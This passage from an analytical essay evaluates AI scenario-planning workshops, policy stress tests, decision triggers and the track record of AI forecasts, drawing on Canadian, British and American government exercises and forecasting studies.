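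The conclusion could still be right. Cass-Beggs and da Mota argue separately that even a small chance of superintelligence would justify having plans, and readers can assess that argument without knowing what happened in Ottawa. The workshop contributed the guests' ideas about what to do, and the appendix is quite informative about those. The group that imagined an American company controlling the only superintelligence debated the benefits at length, while the group that imagined China controlling it identified none, and some members called it "the worst thing that could possibly happen". The guests' answers therefore depended heavily on who controlled the system, which a combined summary would have hidden.

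The appendix also shows how one person's suggestion can become a recommendation in a report. In the closing session, one guest suggested an AI mission office "for these kinds of meetings". A few paragraphs later, establishing one is a "priority recommendation". Incident reporting with whistleblower protection had wide support in the same session, but it is missing from the executive summary, which is the part a minister is most likely to read.

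Claims can become stronger still when other people repeat them. In the Network for Strategic Analysis' *Policy Forum* (2026), a collection of short expert opinions, Balkan Devlen writes that the exercise concluded governments "must prepare now for human-level or superhuman systems within five years". The original finding covered a range of futures that included this possibility, and the report carried a warning that it did not necessarily reflect the views of all participants. Devlen also mentions that the Privy Council Office co-hosted the exercise, so a reader could easily mistake the claim for the Canadian government's position.

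### What "several participants" can bear

Suppose that 18 of the 30 guests, or 60%, had agreed that Canada needs a plan for superintelligence. If they were a random sample of all relevant experts, the usual 95% margin of error would be

1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 30) ≈ 0.18,

or 18 percentage points either way. Support among all experts could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 78%, so the sample would not even establish that most experts agree.

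The real uncertainty is larger because the guests were invited, not randomly sampled. Suppose only 40% of experts think Canada needs such a plan, but they are twice as likely as the others to be invited and to accept. They would then make up an expected (0.4 × 2) / (0.4 × 2 + 0.6), or 57%, of the guests, which is about 17 of the 30. With 300 guests, the margin of error would fall to about six points, but the expected share would still be 57%.

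"Several participants supported the idea" is much weaker evidence than "18 out of 30 participants supported the idea." "Several" could mean three people, and readers can't tell whether the other 27 disagreed, had no opinion or never got to speak. It is enough to show that the idea deserves a closer look, but not that experts support it.

Surveys report agreement more precisely than retreats do. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* draws on answers from 111 national security professionals, so it can give exact shares. A retreat can do the same in a few minutes by holding a private vote on each recommendation. Reporting that "11 agreed, six disagreed and 13 had no view" is far more useful than reporting that "several" agreed, and it identifies nobody.

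### Two ways to be honest about a meeting

The Federation of American Scientists, a US policy research group, held a forum for about 80 people in the US Capitol on 18 September 2025. Its report, *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026), separates a section called "What we heard" from a menu of policy options. The federation says it drew up the options from the discussions and its own later analysis, and that participants do not necessarily endorse them. It also prints the background papers and names its funder, the Future of Life Institute, which was also its partner in the event.

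The report contains no counts, only phrases such as "broadly agreed" and "several speakers". It describes "strong convergence" on the importance of no-regrets actions, but one of the questions the organisers asked the forum was which no-regrets actions the government could take. The "About this report" page at the front mistakenly describes a different event, a June 2025 roundtable on AI and biology, so anyone citing that page would get both the date and the subject wrong.

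*Navigating the AI Policy Crisis* (2026), a two-page summary of a workshop that the training body Social Cyber held on 9 and 16 July 2026, opens with a warning that its points do not represent a consensus and that the framing is largely the organiser's own. Few reports admit this. The warning matters because readers might otherwise assume that the participants agreed on the first of the ten points, that AI policy is a genuine crisis, especially as the title also calls it a crisis.

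After that warning, the summary does little to distinguish the organiser's views from the guests'. Participants chose "power and sovereignty" as the most urgent of five groups of issues, but the summary doesn't give the number of participants or the votes. Most of the other points are unattributed. The federation's report is more useful because it separates the federation's own proposals from the discussion. A convener could easily combine that separation with Social Cyber's warning.

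Reports should also disclose any use of AI in writing them. Ivey Business School (2026) discloses AI-assisted drafting and summarising in a footnote to a workshop report. RAND used AI more heavily for *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, with language models doing the primary drafting while researchers directed, checked and revised the text. Only people who attended a closed meeting can check a summary of it, whereas anyone can check RAND's literature review against the published sources. At least one attendee should therefore compare every claim in an AI draft with the meeting notes.

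A good retreat report therefore needs to include:

- the question, the date, the sponsors and either a guest list or the number of guests of each type
- the background paper as the guests received it
- a label on each finding that shows whether it came from the background paper, the discussion or the writers
- votes on the recommendations, including how many people disagreed or had no view
- the strongest objection to each main recommendation, in words that the objectors have approved
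- who drafted the report, who could comment on it and whether AI helped

### Testing policies against scenarios

A report's recommendations still need to be compared with the alternatives. According to Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026), GO-Science wants departments to test a plan against each of its latest scenarios, find where the plan fails and note which changes would help in several of them. Departments should also work out which changes they can make now and which depend on other people. GO-Science also recommends backcasting, in which a team picks a desirable future and works backwards from 2030 to find the steps that would lead there.

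The simplest stress test is a table with policies in the rows and scenarios in the columns. Suppose a government is deciding how to bring AI into its tax offices, hospitals and benefits system. A fast rollout does well if AI changes slowly, but if progress accelerates, it leaves the government with outdated systems that are hard to secure. A staged rollout gives up some early gains to limit that risk. The third option is to build testing and backup systems first. The figures below are invented and show net benefits in millions of dollars.

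| Policy | AI stalls | Progress continues | Progress accelerates | Average | Worst result | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast rollout | 120 | 80 | −60 | 47 | −60 | 90 |
| Staged rollout | 60 | 50 | 10 | 40 | 10 | 60 |
| Safeguards first | 20 | 25 | 30 | 25 | 20 | 100 |

Regret is the gap between a policy's result and the best available result in the same scenario. If progress accelerates, for example, the fast rollout loses 60 and building safeguards first gains 30, so the fast rollout's regret is 90.

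Each decision rule leads to a different policy. The fast rollout has the best average result, building safeguards first has the best worst-case result, and the staged rollout has the smallest maximum regret. All three rules are defensible. The average suits a government that makes many decisions of this size, since its gains and losses will tend to even out. The worst case matters most if a loss would be very hard to recover from. A minister who expects to be blamed for missing the best option may prefer to minimise regret. As with the rules for combining probabilities, a government should choose its decision rule before it sees the table.

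The average assumes that the three scenarios are equally likely, which the guests may not believe. Instead of settling on a probability, the government can calculate where its choice would change. Let q be the chance that progress accelerates, and split the rest equally between the other two scenarios. The expected benefits are then

fast rollout: 100 − 160q
staged rollout: 55 − 45q
safeguards first: 22.5 + 7.5q.

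The fast rollout is best if the chance of acceleration (q) is below 39%, the staged rollout if it is between 39% and 62%, and safeguards first if it is higher. Guests who put q at 45% and 60% can stop arguing, because the staged rollout is best at both estimates. If their estimates are 30% and 45%, the disagreement is worth more of their time, because it affects which policy is best.

The figures in such a table are hard to get right. A retreat can produce rough ones, but participants who like a policy will tend to give it high scores throughout the table. It helps if the people who score the policies are not the ones who proposed them, and if they record the reason for each score so that others can challenge it.

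### No-regrets actions and necessary bets

The staged rollout and safeguards first are both worth their cost in every scenario, so both are no-regrets actions in the usual sense. But safeguards first has the largest regret in the table, because the government would miss out on 100 million dollars if AI stalled. There may be a much better way to spend the money than on a no-regrets action.

Cass-Beggs and da Mota list 11 "no regrets" policies, including support for displaced workers, stronger cyber defences, and stores of knowledge that would survive an internet shutdown. Their test is looser than the usual one because a policy qualifies if it is "likely useful in all or multiple scenarios". Almost any policy would meet that test, so it matters more whether a policy's benefits outweigh its drawbacks, but the list includes no costs or other drawbacks. For instance, limiting AI in key military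 decisions could put a country at a disadvantage if its rivals do not do the same.

They add a category, "necessary bets", for policies likely to be needed to prevent the worst outcomes in a particular scenario. For "AI Stall", these include removing regulatory obstacles to rapid adoption. For "Rogue ASI", they include emergency "kill switches", stockpiles and citizen defence brigades. The guests suggested several of these emergency measures.

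Governments would normally carry out no-regrets policies now and only prepare the others. Cass-Beggs and da Mota argue that governments may need to implement both as soon as possible, because AI's course is very uncertain, its capabilities could advance suddenly, and the stakes are extremely high. This is a serious argument, particularly for international agreements, which governments can hardly negotiate in a few weeks.

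However, some of the bets conflict, such as rapid adoption for one scenario and international limits on the overall level of adoption, if needed, for another. The authors describe the cost of acting now as relatively modest compared with the stakes, but they don't estimate it, and stockpiles, defence brigades and a new system for distributing income could be very expensive. A government could instead start with the slowest part of each bet. For example, it could draft an agreement, find out who would sign it and train inspectors long before asking anyone to stop building anything.

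### Robust decision making

Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of RAND describe a more thorough version of the stress test, called robust decision making, in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). Analysts start with a policy, without first agreeing on how likely each future is, and use a computer model to test it under hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions. They look for what the failures have in common, change the policy to deal with those conditions, and run it again. They ask only at the end whether the remaining failures are likely enough to justify a different choice, as in the calculation with q above.

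American water planners have used the method on the Colorado River. Nobody knows how much rain will fall or how quickly demand will grow, but the planners know fairly well how water moves through reservoirs, so their models can show what happens under each assumption about rain and demand.

AI policy has nothing comparable. RAND's 2026 report on AGI forecasting acknowledges that no models with validated parameters link technical capability to changes in society. Running a bad model 10,000 times would only make guesses look precise. Retreat participants can still take the questions in the same order, looking for the conditions that would make a plan fail before they argue about how probable those conditions are. If the staged rollout fails only when AI progress accelerates and the government cannot test new systems itself, the obvious addition is testing capacity.

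### Triggers

A government that cannot tell which scenario it is in can decide in advance what evidence would change its mind. In Ottawa, one guest asked what "objective measures and milestones" to watch. The workshop recommended monitoring capabilities with concrete metrics and triggers, but the report does not suggest specific thresholds.

RAND's report offers two. Planners would need to revise the assumptions behind longer timelines if AI systems could complete multiweek software engineering projects on their own, or if AI systems substantially automated more than half of AI research. It also suggests different kinds of evidence for different policies:

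- Security measures should respond to what AI systems can demonstrably do, even before their release.
- Support for workers can respond to observed job losses and wage changes, but the government has to build the systems for delivering it beforehand.
- Investment in research and skills should continue whatever the forecasts say, because stopping and starting is costly.

Later in the same report, however, the RAND researchers warn against treating indicators as trip wires that set off automatic responses. AI systems have already passed professional exams and mastered tests that were meant to stay difficult for years, but no single milestone changed policy dramatically. Thresholds are hard to specify in advance, and people disagree about what they mean once AI crosses them. The two positions are compatible if a trigger starts a review instead of a fixed response.

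The two proposed triggers need more work before a government could use them. It would have to decide whether a software project still counts as autonomous if an engineer checks it once a day. It would also need an agreement or a law that gives it data on the share of AI research done by AI. That data is mostly visible only to AI companies, and RAND notes that they may be reluctant to disclose it because of competition and possible regulation.

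Measurement error is another reason to begin with a review. Suppose the trigger is that a model completes at least 10 of 20 secret test projects. A model with a true success rate of only 40% would reach that threshold by luck about 24% of the time. If evaluators test six such models in a year, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 81%. That risk would be intolerable if an alarm shut down an industry, but acceptable if it led to a two-week review with more tests.

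The government also has to compare how much warning a trigger gives with how long the response takes. If a backup system takes 18 months to build and the trigger is likely to come 12 months before the danger, the government must do at least six months of the work before the trigger. A complete trigger specifies the event, the data source, the official who checks it and how often, and the required action and its deadline in days.

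### Did anyone use the results?

Governments rarely publish the reasons for a decision in enough detail to trace it to a meeting. The easiest test of a retreat's influence is to compare its recommendations with later policy, but a match can be a coincidence.

The Government of Canada published *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026) on 4 June 2026, more than 14 months after the Ottawa workshop. The strategy does not mention AGI, superintelligence or the workshop, but it promises 50 million Canadian dollars for the Canadian AI Safety Institute to track emerging risks and evaluate models. It also commits the government to working with leading AI companies on cyber and national security threats. It therefore addresses security more than the introduction to the Network for Strategic Analysis forum suggests.

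Those measures resemble some of the workshop's advice, but they may have come from the more than 11,000 submissions the government received or from its 28-member task force. The strategy's most prominent goal is adoption, with a target of raising the share of businesses that use AI from 12% to 60% by 2034. Faster adoption is also the main policy response to "AI Stall", the scenario that Cass-Beggs and da Mota called highly unrealistic. From the public record, the workshop's influence on policy looks small so far, though it may have been greater on classified or internal work. Devlen hopes that Canada's planned National Security Strategy will address the more extreme risks.

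The British scenarios have a clearer route into government. GO-Science produced the first set for the AI Safety Summit of November 2023, and the government published GO-Science's report on future risks alongside the summit's main discussion paper. The science and technology ministry and the AI Security Institute helped to develop the 2026 set, which the chief scientific adviser wants to become a "shared baseline" for planning across government. Officials' involvement does not show that any department dropped, delayed or redesigned a policy because of the scenarios. GO-Science could find out by asking departments each year to name one decision that the scenarios had changed.

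In the United States, Congress has made some of this work a legal duty. The defence authorisation act for the 2026 fiscal year required the Department of Defense to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by April 2026. The committee must examine how advanced AI, including AGI, may develop and what the department should do, and report to Congress by 31 January 2027. Most retreats lack a permanent client with a deadline. But the law is not clear evidence that retreats work, since many people were urging Congress to take AGI seriously.

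Governments can also end their own futures work quickly. The Strategic Futures Group, part of the US intelligence community, wrote *Global Trends*, a series of public reports on the coming decades that began in 1997 and appeared about every four years. In August 2025 the Director of National Intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, announced the group's closure. Her office accused it of breaking professional standards in a draft of the next edition to promote a political agenda at odds with the president's priorities. Whether or not the accusation was fair, an office that reports to political leaders depends on their willingness to consider futures they dislike. Leaders would find it harder to close an outside convener, although they could more easily ignore its work.

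The best-documented case comes from pandemic planning, not AI. In October 2016, about 950 people took part in Exercise Cygnus, a three-day simulation of a severe flu pandemic in the United Kingdom. The official report concluded that the country's plans and capabilities were not sufficient for such a pandemic, and made 22 detailed recommendations. By June 2020, months into the Covid-19 pandemic, officials had completed only eight of them. The government had moved many of the staff responsible to prepare for leaving the European Union without a deal.

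Useful work followed the exercise, including a draft flu pandemic law that officials adapted into the Coronavirus Act 2020. But completing all 22 recommendations would still have left large gaps. Cygnus began in the seventh week of an imagined outbreak, so the players did not practise stopping a new disease before it spread. The government did not publish the report until October 2020, after a leak, and the delay made it hard for outsiders to ask about the unfinished work.

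AI retreats could avoid some of this with little effort. The British government normally replies to reports from parliamentary select committees within two months, and a convener can ask its client to agree to something similar before the retreat. The client would say whether it accepts each recommendation, rejects it or is already carrying it out, and why. It would also assign each accepted recommendation a named official and a date. Social Cyber's workshop moved in this direction by asking participants what a 90-day plan for their own organisation should contain. If the Privy Council Office replied in this way to the 11 "no regrets" policies from Ottawa, Canadians could see which ones the government accepted and check a year later whether it had carried them out.

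## Testing what such exercises can establish

A government can carry out every recommendation from a retreat and still be badly prepared, because the exercise may have misled the people who wrote them. Evaluators need to test separately whether working through scenarios improves people's judgement, whether the scenarios include what later happens, and whether the participants' forecasts are accurate. Participants might learn to think more carefully by discussing scenarios that never happen, and those who forecast well may already have done so before the retreat.

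### Experiments on scenario planning

By 1981, 38% of the Fortune 1000, a list of the largest American companies, reported using scenarios. Little research has tested whether they help. A literature search in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts’ Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) found only three experiments on how scenarios affect managers' judgement, all with students as subjects. The paper also explains that looking at how decisions turned out cannot settle the question, because too many other things affect the outcome. A 2001 study found that companies that used scenarios grew faster and made more profit, but successful companies may have more time and money for scenario planning.

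Two of the three experiments measured confidence, with opposite results. In 1993 Paul Schoemaker found that business students gave wider ranges for figures such as profit margins after using scenarios, which suggests that they had become less confident. In 1996 Kristine Kuhn and Janet Sniezek, the only ones to use a control group, found that psychology students became more confident in their forecasts of things like world population.

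In the third experiment, *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning* (Meissner and Wulf, 2013) tested 252 graduate management students for framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same facts are described differently, for example as a 90% chance of survival instead of a 10% chance of death. Scenario planning reduced this bias, which is encouraging because a minister's choice should not depend on how an official words the briefing. It also improved decision quality more than traditional planning tools did, but this result is weaker because, according to Phadnis and colleagues, the students rated their own decisions.

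Phadnis and colleagues tested people who knew the subject. They ran one-day workshops at three American transport agencies, where freight executives, government planners and other invited experts judged real investments, such as highways and rail lines, over a 30-year horizon. The researchers randomly assigned each expert to one of three or four scenarios, keeping the mix of occupations similar across groups. The experts gave recommendations before seeing any scenario and again after an afternoon of hearing from the other groups. At the first two agencies, they also gave recommendations in between, after a morning working on their own scenario.

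The main results were:

- Confidence barely changed overall. At a seaport, experts were on average 81.1% sure of their recommendations beforehand and 81.4% sure at the end of the day, although they had changed 198 of 285 individual judgements.
- Working with a single scenario pulled people towards whatever suited it. Among the judgements that changed at the port, 63% became more favourable when the group had found the investment useful in its scenario, compared with 47% for all investments.
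- The surest experts moved least. At the port, they changed 37% of the judgements they had been certain about, compared with 71% of all judgements.
- Seeing several scenarios made experts favour flexibility. At a federal agency, the share of recommendations for the least flexible option, committing to specific projects, fell from 65% to 50%. The share for a much more flexible option rose from 12% to 23%.

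The agencies needed everyone's advice, so there was no control group. People often answer differently when asked the same question twice, and some of these changes would have happened without scenarios. The federal agency's questionnaire also indicated which options were more flexible, so the experts could have guessed what the organisers hoped to see. Its 351 pairs of answers came from only 27 people, so a statistical test that treats the pairs as independent overstates the evidence.

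Even if scenarios did cause the shift, a flexible plan isn't always better. It can cost more and take longer, which is a waste if the future turns out as expected. Phadnis and colleagues claim only to test whether scenarios affect judgement.

AI retreats often give each group of participants one scenario and ask for recommendations. A group that has spent the morning on rogue superintelligence will probably favour measures that guard against it. Conveners should therefore hold the final vote after all participants have heard about the other scenarios.

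A later laboratory study, *Overcoming strategic persistence*, came closer to measuring whether decisions improve, because its task had a right answer. Participants played a strategy game over several rounds and had to change their strategy to succeed. Analysing multiple scenarios helped them switch by strengthening their belief in a new strategy, though how much it helped depended on how well they had been doing. But because changing was always the right answer, a method that made people abandon good strategies too quickly would have looked just as successful. A fairer test would include games in which it is best to keep the same strategy.

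Scenario work may also amplify a bias that people bring to it. *There Is No Such Thing As Unbiased Scenario Planning* describes laboratory and field studies in which managers, executives and postgraduates first received real but one-sided views of the business environment. These views greatly changed both how the participants saw the future and which scenarios they built. A convener who sends out a slanted background paper cannot count on the scenario session to correct the slant.

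Organizers could get better evidence by randomly assigning half the participants to scenario work and half to an ordinary discussion of the same length, then having judges compare the resulting plans without knowing which group produced them. With 15 people in each half, one retreat could reliably detect only a very large effect of about one standard deviation, which is the gap between an average plan and one better than 84% of the others. The combined results from ten retreats with the same design could reveal an effect a third as large.

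### The British scenarios three years on

An annex to GO-Science's 2026 report matches its scenarios with those from 2023, so readers can see how well the earlier set has held up. The scores run from 1 to 5.

| 2023 scenario | Closest 2026 scenario | Capability | Access | Safety | Use | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Disappoints | Slow Burn | 1 → 1 | 1 → 3 | 4 → 4 | 2 → 1 | 3 → 3 |
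| AI "Wild West" | Open Frontier | 3 → 1 | 5 → 5 | 2 → 2 | 3 → 3 | 2 → 2 |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | Transformation Economy | 4 → 3 | 1 → 1 | 5 → 4 | 3 → 5 | 1 → 1 |
| Advanced AI on a Knife Edge | Take-Off | 5 → 5 | 1 → 2 | 4 → 1 | 5 → 4 | 2 → 1 |

The first set of scenarios anticipated later developments fairly well. GO-Science included futures with rapid progress, powerful open models and little international cooperation, and by 2026 all three had partly come about. It also warned that parts of the scenarios might soon become dated.

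"AI Disappoints" became outdated fastest. In that scenario, AI improves only somewhat after the early 2020s, and investors start looking for the next big thing. GO-Science reports in the 2026 set that capital spending by the largest technology firms more than doubled between 2023 and 2025. It also cites METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, which found that the length of software task the best models could complete about half the time rose from roughly four minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. Investors could still be disappointed by 2030, but the scenario's modest technical progress is no longer possible.

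The scores in the two sets are not directly comparable, because GO-Science changed the scale. The lowest capability score now stands for much better AI than it did in 2023, so the drop from 3 to 1 between "AI 'Wild West'" and "Open Frontier" does not mean weaker AI. The annex also contains a small mistake, giving the new access score for "Slow Burn" as 2 when the scenario itself has 3.

In the fifth scenario of 2023, "Unpredictable Advanced AI", anyone could obtain extremely capable open models, so it had the top score for both capability and access. GO-Science merged it into "Take-Off" because the two overlapped, and added the more hopeful "Augmented Growth" in its place. But in "Take-Off" the notable developers have stopped releasing open models, and in the 2026 set the top score for access is paired only with the lowest score for capability. So a department can no longer use the set to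 test what it would do if people could download AI that outperforms experts. The European tabletop exercises of 2026 did include a danger of this kind.

### A floor that lasted three months

Two of the five scenarios in the 2026 set, "Slow Burn" and "Open Frontier", have the lowest capability score. GO-Science describes AI at this level as able to support scientific discoveries but unable to "autonomously drive breakthroughs". This AI is better than experts at software engineering, cybersecurity and optimisation, but AI surpasses them at mathematics only at the next level up.

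GO-Science published the set on 15 June 2026. In September, AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics, which concerns whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. Live Science reported that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October. Further major results followed in November and early December.

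As a general limit on what AI can do in 2030, the floor was wrong about mathematics within three months. GO-Science could reply that mathematics is a special case, because a computer can check a proof, which makes it easier to train AI to produce one. Nobody can check a new drug or a negotiating strategy that way, and AI may still be far from making breakthroughs in those areas by itself. For one result among hundreds, there is also a dispute about how much the agents did alone. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about Buckmaster's unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen.

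It also looks low for software. At the lowest capability level, AI in 2030 completes software tasks that would take an experienced person days. GO-Science puts METR's figure at 12 hours in February 2026 and says elsewhere in the same report that such figures double about every seven months. In "Slow Burn", progress slows only after 2028. Even if the doubling stopped at the start of that year, there would have been 23 months of it, and the figure would have reached

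12 × 2^(23/7) ≈ 117 hours,

or almost three working weeks. METR's measure requires success only half the time, and the scenario may refer to tasks that AI completes more reliably, which would explain part of the gap.

An official who tests a research policy against "Slow Burn" is therefore planning for a 2030 in which AI is worse at mathematics than it was in December 2026. The economic side of the scenario has been more accurate. Todd notes that, as most forecasters expected, AI has not yet had large effects on GDP or employment. GO-Science could raise the minimum level of AI capability it assumes and keep the scenario's slow adoption and limited job losses.

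The Department of Health and Social Care has already done something similar. It took high AI capability as given because it thought the important question was how well the health system would use AI. It adapted only the three scenarios with more capable AI and extended them further into the future. The autumn's results support its assumption about capability. But those three scenarios also score 4 or 5 out of 5 for adoption. Unless the department changed those scores when it adapted the scenarios, it did not test its plans against a future in which AI is highly capable but hospitals are slow to use it.

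### Why a set of scenarios rarely fails

If the real future can mix several of GO-Science's scenarios, almost nothing could prove the set wrong. A set that covered every possible future would always include the real one, but it would help a planner no more than a forecast that tomorrow's temperature will be between −50°C and 50°C.

Statisticians have a way to score ranges that penalises both excessive width and misses. For a range that is meant to have an 80% chance of containing the result, the score is

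width of the range + 10 × the distance by which the result falls outside it,

and lower scores are better. If one team expects AI to get between 10 and 90 on some test and another expects between 20 and 40, a result of 35 gives them scores of 80 and 20. The narrow range wins easily. If the result is 50, the first team still scores 80, but the second scores 20 + 10 × 10 = 120.

Scenario teams could use this rule if they stated the lowest and highest values in their scenarios for a few measurable quantities, and how often they expect the true value to fall between them. They could also list some events that would fall outside the set of scenarios. GO-Science did part of this by describing the ends of its scales in words. It deserves some credit for this, because the descriptions allow outsiders to criticize its lower limit.

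AI 2027 goes further by including many dates and figures in its story. Two of its writers, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), compared it with events in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and estimated that progress on its quantitative measures was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. In July 2026 they raised this estimate to about 75%. An event the story places 12 months after its starting point would arrive after about 18 months at 65% of the predicted pace, and after about 16 months at 75%.

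Writers who grade their own work have some room to choose a flattering method. Lifland and Kokotajlo would have got 75% instead of 65% in their original assessment if they had averaged individual predictions rather than categories, and they explain why they preferred the lower figure. AI 2027 was also too cautious in places. In the scenario, the largest AI company earns US$38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around US$65 billion, according to Todd. AI 2027 has been a better guide to the speed of AI progress than most of the forecasts Todd reviewed, although many readers dismissed it as extreme.

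### The record of AI forecasters

The largest test of forecasts about catastrophic risks began in 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 subject experts and superforecasters (people with an excellent record in earlier forecasting contests). They answered 172 questions on AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 questions with known answers so far.

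The AI results surprised both groups. The table gives the average probability each group had assigned to what happened on three tests of language models and in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students.

| Result | Superforecasters | Subject experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (general knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
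| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold-medal standard by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

All four results depended on language models improving quickly, so it is fairer to count them as one large surprise than as four. If they had been independent, the chance of all four happening would be 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' figures and 1 in 500 by the experts'.

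The same participants overestimated progress in some climate technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was, and they expected machines to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines did. Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did much better than educated members of the public. However, individual forecasters did not beat a simple rule that continued the current trend, or even one that assumed no change. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still did not beat the trend rule.

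The institute also looked for a link between accuracy on these questions and beliefs about the risk of disaster by 2100, and found almost none. Forecasters who were right about 2024 disagree about 2100 as much as everyone else does. This is a problem for governments, which would like to identify the best forecasters and ask them about the dangers of advanced AI.

Todd's review covers a more recent period and includes forecasts from the institute's LEAP panel, which Todd joined in August 2025.

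| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd, higher than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd, well above average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task AI completes 80% of the time (METR) | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
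| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | US$90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | US$100 billion by July 2026 |

The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve something like a Millennium Prize problem was about 2054. Todd had given it a 7% chance of happening by December 2027.

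Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI the most, that experts underestimated it somewhat less, and that company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. The timing of the review exaggerates the underestimation a little, because in October 2026 a forecast for the end of the year could already have proved too low but could not yet have proved too high. Timing cannot explain a gap as large as the one on FrontierMath. The company leaders' good record may not show forecasting skill, because anyone who always predicts rapid progress will seem accurate after 18 months of it.

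Forecasts for a shorter period were much better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares a survey's median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the best system scored 40.7%. Forecasters were fairly close on several other tests, but 20 percentage points too low on one about cybersecurity. In the next nine months, the FrontierMath score rose by more than 50 points. A government can probably rely on a good panel to forecast AI progress one year ahead, but much less so three years ahead.

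Experts can also be wrong about the present. In a 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, 46 biosecurity experts and 22 superforecasters estimated the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The experts' median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a team of top virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Most expected AI to reach that level only after 2030, but a model available in 2025 already had. The study was still useful because it asked conditional questions, and an official could use the answers as soon as the test result was known. For example, the experts thought that controls on AI models and mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA would bring the risk back down to about 0.4%.

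### Three forecasts in eight months

The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, updates its forecasts regularly, so outsiders can watch them change. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), published in April, moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that their forecasts had hardly changed and that they felt somewhat more confident in them.

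Less than three months later, they changed their forecasts sharply. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that most of the recent acceleration came from AI itself. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even the most aggressive version of their August model had given this less than a 4% chance. They all now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows development. In August, the most bullish of them had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

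The model was probably wrong, since the speed-up had only a 4% chance if it was right, and the group has started looking for the reason. A reader who was 90% sure of the model in August, and who thought such a speed-up had a 50% chance if the model was wrong, should now be about 42% sure of it.

The new forecast deserves attention because the group publishes its reasoning and admits its mistakes. Its methods mostly give dates between early 2027 and mid-2028, but they are not independent confirmations, because several use METR's estimate, which has a wide range. Another uses AI company employees' reports of how much faster AI makes them work, which people can misjudge. RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cites a 2025 METR trial in which experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI but believed it had made them 20% faster. Today's tools are far better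 than those in the trial, but its result is still a good reason to measure speed instead of asking people about it.

### Missing scores, shared errors and self-defeating forecasts

According to RAND's report, the field lacks resolved forecasts for checking calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often things happen. If an expert gives each of a series of unrelated events a 10% chance when the true chance is 20%, it would take about 85 events to have an 80% chance of detecting the error. At eight questions per retreat, the expert would have to attend eleven retreats, and the check could be completed only once the outcomes were known.

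Conveners could build such a record together by asking some of the same questions and having an independent body score all the answers. RAND recommends that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict, and that someone systematically compare influential models with what happens.

RAND also points out that surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates for human-level AI. In the large survey of AI researchers, the forecast date for machines that outperform people at every task came forward by 13 years between one survey and the next. RAND regards the agreement as a stronger signal because the methods are independent, though it adds that they all have significant limitations. Their independence is doubtful, because the people who answer surveys have probably read about the models, and traders in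 prediction markets can read both the surveys and the models.

A simple formula shows how much shared errors matter. If n forecasters are equally good and the average correlation between their errors is r, their average is about as accurate as that of

n / [1 + (n − 1)r]

independent forecasters. With 30 guests and a correlation of 0.2, the result is 4.4. With a correlation of 0.5, it is 1.9, so a full retreat provides about as much information as two people. This also helps to explain why the median forecast in the 2022 tournament was better than most individuals' but did not prevent the surprise about AI. Averaging removes the mistakes that differ between people and leaves the ones they share.

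Forecasts can also change what they predict, a problem that RAND calls reflexivity. Lifland and colleagues hope their forecast will help persuade people that companies should pause or slow the development of the most advanced AI. If it does, AI will not replace AI researchers in 2027, and nobody will find out whether the forecast was right. Conversely, officials who hear that a rival country is about to build human-level AI may start a race that brings it sooner.

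Conditional forecasts only partly solve this problem. An expert can give one date assuming a pause and another assuming no pause, but only the forecast whose condition occurs can be scored.

### Whether preparedness can replace accuracy

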